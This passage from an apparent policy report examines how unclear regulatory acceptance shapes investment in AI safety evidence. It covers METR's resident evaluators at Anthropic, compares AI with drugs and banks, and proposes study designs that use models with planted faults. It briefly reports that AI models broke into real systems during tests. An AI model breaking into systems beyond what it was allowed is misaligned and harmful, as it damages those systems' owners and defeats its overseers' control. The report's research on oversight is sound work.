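Public evidence does not show whether they did. Several companies began to develop a shared way to judge how severe a jailbreak is, but that work addresses the criterion rather than the defences. Anthropic's huge transcript search addressed a different problem, models that had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed the first of those incidents less than two months after the directive, so even if its accounts showed a jump in security spending that autumn, it would be hard to tell which event had caused it.

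### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has also started to let outsiders assess its evidence from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

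These arrangements are voluntary, but they followed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. So they are weak evidence that developers would have done the same without government pressure.

A resident evaluator could help a developer like Ashdown well before a model is finished. Ashdown could show the evaluator early inspection results and learn which objections to expect, much as it could with the small pilot study that made investment worthwhile in the earlier example. The evaluator's approval would not bind a regulator, so Ashdown would benefit most if officials gave the evaluator's opinion some weight.

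Published reviews could also help other developers. Anyone can read METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey and avoid the same mistakes. But Anthropic may redact confidential information. In METR's study of AI research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival therefore learns METR's conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. This limits free riding but makes the precedent less useful.

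Access alone also does not make judgements consistent. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. If a second evaluator could not repeat the first one's work, acceptance would depend on which evaluator a developer asked.

### How AI differs from drugs, devices and banks

Developers of frontier models face different incentives from the companies in the earlier studies.

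| | Drugs and medical devices | Bank capital models | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | Many | Few in some markets: 13 British firms have approved trading models | Few: at least 12 have safety frameworks |
| Time between products | Usually years | A model can stay in use for a decade or more | Often months |
| If the regulator refuses the evidence | The company generally cannot sell the product | The bank uses the standard formula | The developer can often release anyway |
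| Use before approval | Mostly in controlled studies | Banks can use models for their own decisions | Staff may already use the model heavily |
| Value of the method without acceptance | Often high for research, low for some specialised studies | High for managing risk, low for some regulatory tests | Potentially high for finding faults and preventing incidents |

Regulatory acceptance is worth less to AI developers because they can often release a model without approval. Suppose a model will earn $1 billion if released, and better evidence would raise the chance of satisfying officials by five percentage points. If approval is compulsory, the evidence is worth $50 million. If officials block only one in ten of the models that fail to satisfy them, it is worth $5 million, too little to justify a $10 million method. Doubt about acceptance should therefore deter less investment in AI safety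 methods than it does in medicine, but clear criteria should also attract less.

This could change quickly. The June directive showed that the US government can withdraw a model, and the EU can now enforce its rules. The more often officials block models, the more the evidence from drugs and devices will apply.

Slow acceptance does much more damage when product cycles are short. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by August it had built two successors to Mythos 5, a later model. A drug biomarker project that took the median time at each step needed 51 months just to get its study plan accepted. A developer that replaced its models every four months would go through about 12 generations in that time. Advance acceptance would be useful only if it covered the method rather than a single model, and if the method kept working as models changed.

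AI researchers, however, can collect the first evidence for a method far sooner than drug companies can. To validate a surrogate endpoint, drug companies may have to wait years to see what happens to patients. Ashdown could train many small models with planted faults and test its inspection method on all of them within months. It would still have to show that the method worked on larger models, whose faults nobody had planted.

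A review at the point of release would also miss some of the risks from using models internally before then. In August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addressed this kind of use in a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A developer whose own systems are at risk has a reason to pay for good monitoring or inspection regardless of what officials think. As with banks' internal risk management, doubt about whether regulators will accept a method may discourage that work less than it discourages the extra studies needed to convince an outsider.

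The small number of developers should make it easier to share the cost of those studies. In the drug example, one company had to organise ten competitors to pay for a biomarker. Four leading developers have already taken part in the same METR pilot. But a small industry is also harder to study, because a change at one company can look like an industry-wide trend.

### A study that could measure the effect

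Neither the review of industry practice nor the British surveys separate the effect of doubt about regulatory acceptance from the effects of cost, lack of skills and the prospect of a legal duty. There may be no study of AI developers that does. Researchers could carry one out if developers gave them confidential records of the staff time and computing power used for each assurance method.

The EU would be a good place to test this, because its duties for general-purpose models already apply. Suppose the AI Office announced what kinds of inspection evidence it would accept for cyber risks, and did the same for biological risks two years later. The duty would stay the same, so the first announcement would change only how clear the criteria were. Researchers could then compare inspection work on the two risks within each company.

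Rogers used this difference-in-differences method for medical devices, but here a developer might move staff from one risk to the other. If monthly spending on cyber inspection rose from 10 to 13 and spending on biological inspection fell from 10 to 7, the estimated effect would be 6, even though total inspection spending had not changed. The researchers would have to report the totals as well as the difference.

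Timing could also distort a comparison of spending before and after the criteria are published. A developer that planned to spend 10 units in each of two years might spend nothing in the first, after officials announce that criteria are coming, and 20 in the second, once the criteria are published. The comparison would show a large increase even though total spending had not changed. Spending records should therefore begin before the announcement and continue for several years afterwards.

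The small number of AI developers would limit what a study could show. If criteria had no effect and each developer was equally likely to spend more or less, all five developers in a study would move in the same direction 6.25% of the time, so even a unanimous result would miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. With 12 developers, ten moving in the same direction would meet that standard.

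The American lawsuit over the federal framework might provide another comparison. If a court ordered the government to publish the framework, companies that missed the August briefing would learn its contents for the first time, while those that attended would learn much less. The publication date would not depend on developers' progress, whereas it might if officials waited for a method to mature before publishing criteria. However, the framework seems to cover which models officials will review more than what evidence will satisfy them, so publishing it might affect investment very little.

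An experiment with managers could include many more firms. Researchers could ask several hundred people who control technical budgets to divide a hypothetical $10 million between familiar tests, a new inspection method and other work. Each would read a description of the rules that independently included or omitted, at random, a duty to provide evidence, a large penalty and a clear statement of what the regulator accepts. This would separate the effects of the three features on hypothetical spending. The company records could show whether people made similar choices with real budgets.

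Neither design would show whether the extra spending produced better evidence. To find out, researchers could give the participating developers a set of models with planted faults before the criteria appeared and a fresh set two years later, then count how many faults each developer's methods found. They would need a comparison group here too, since methods might have improved without the criteria.
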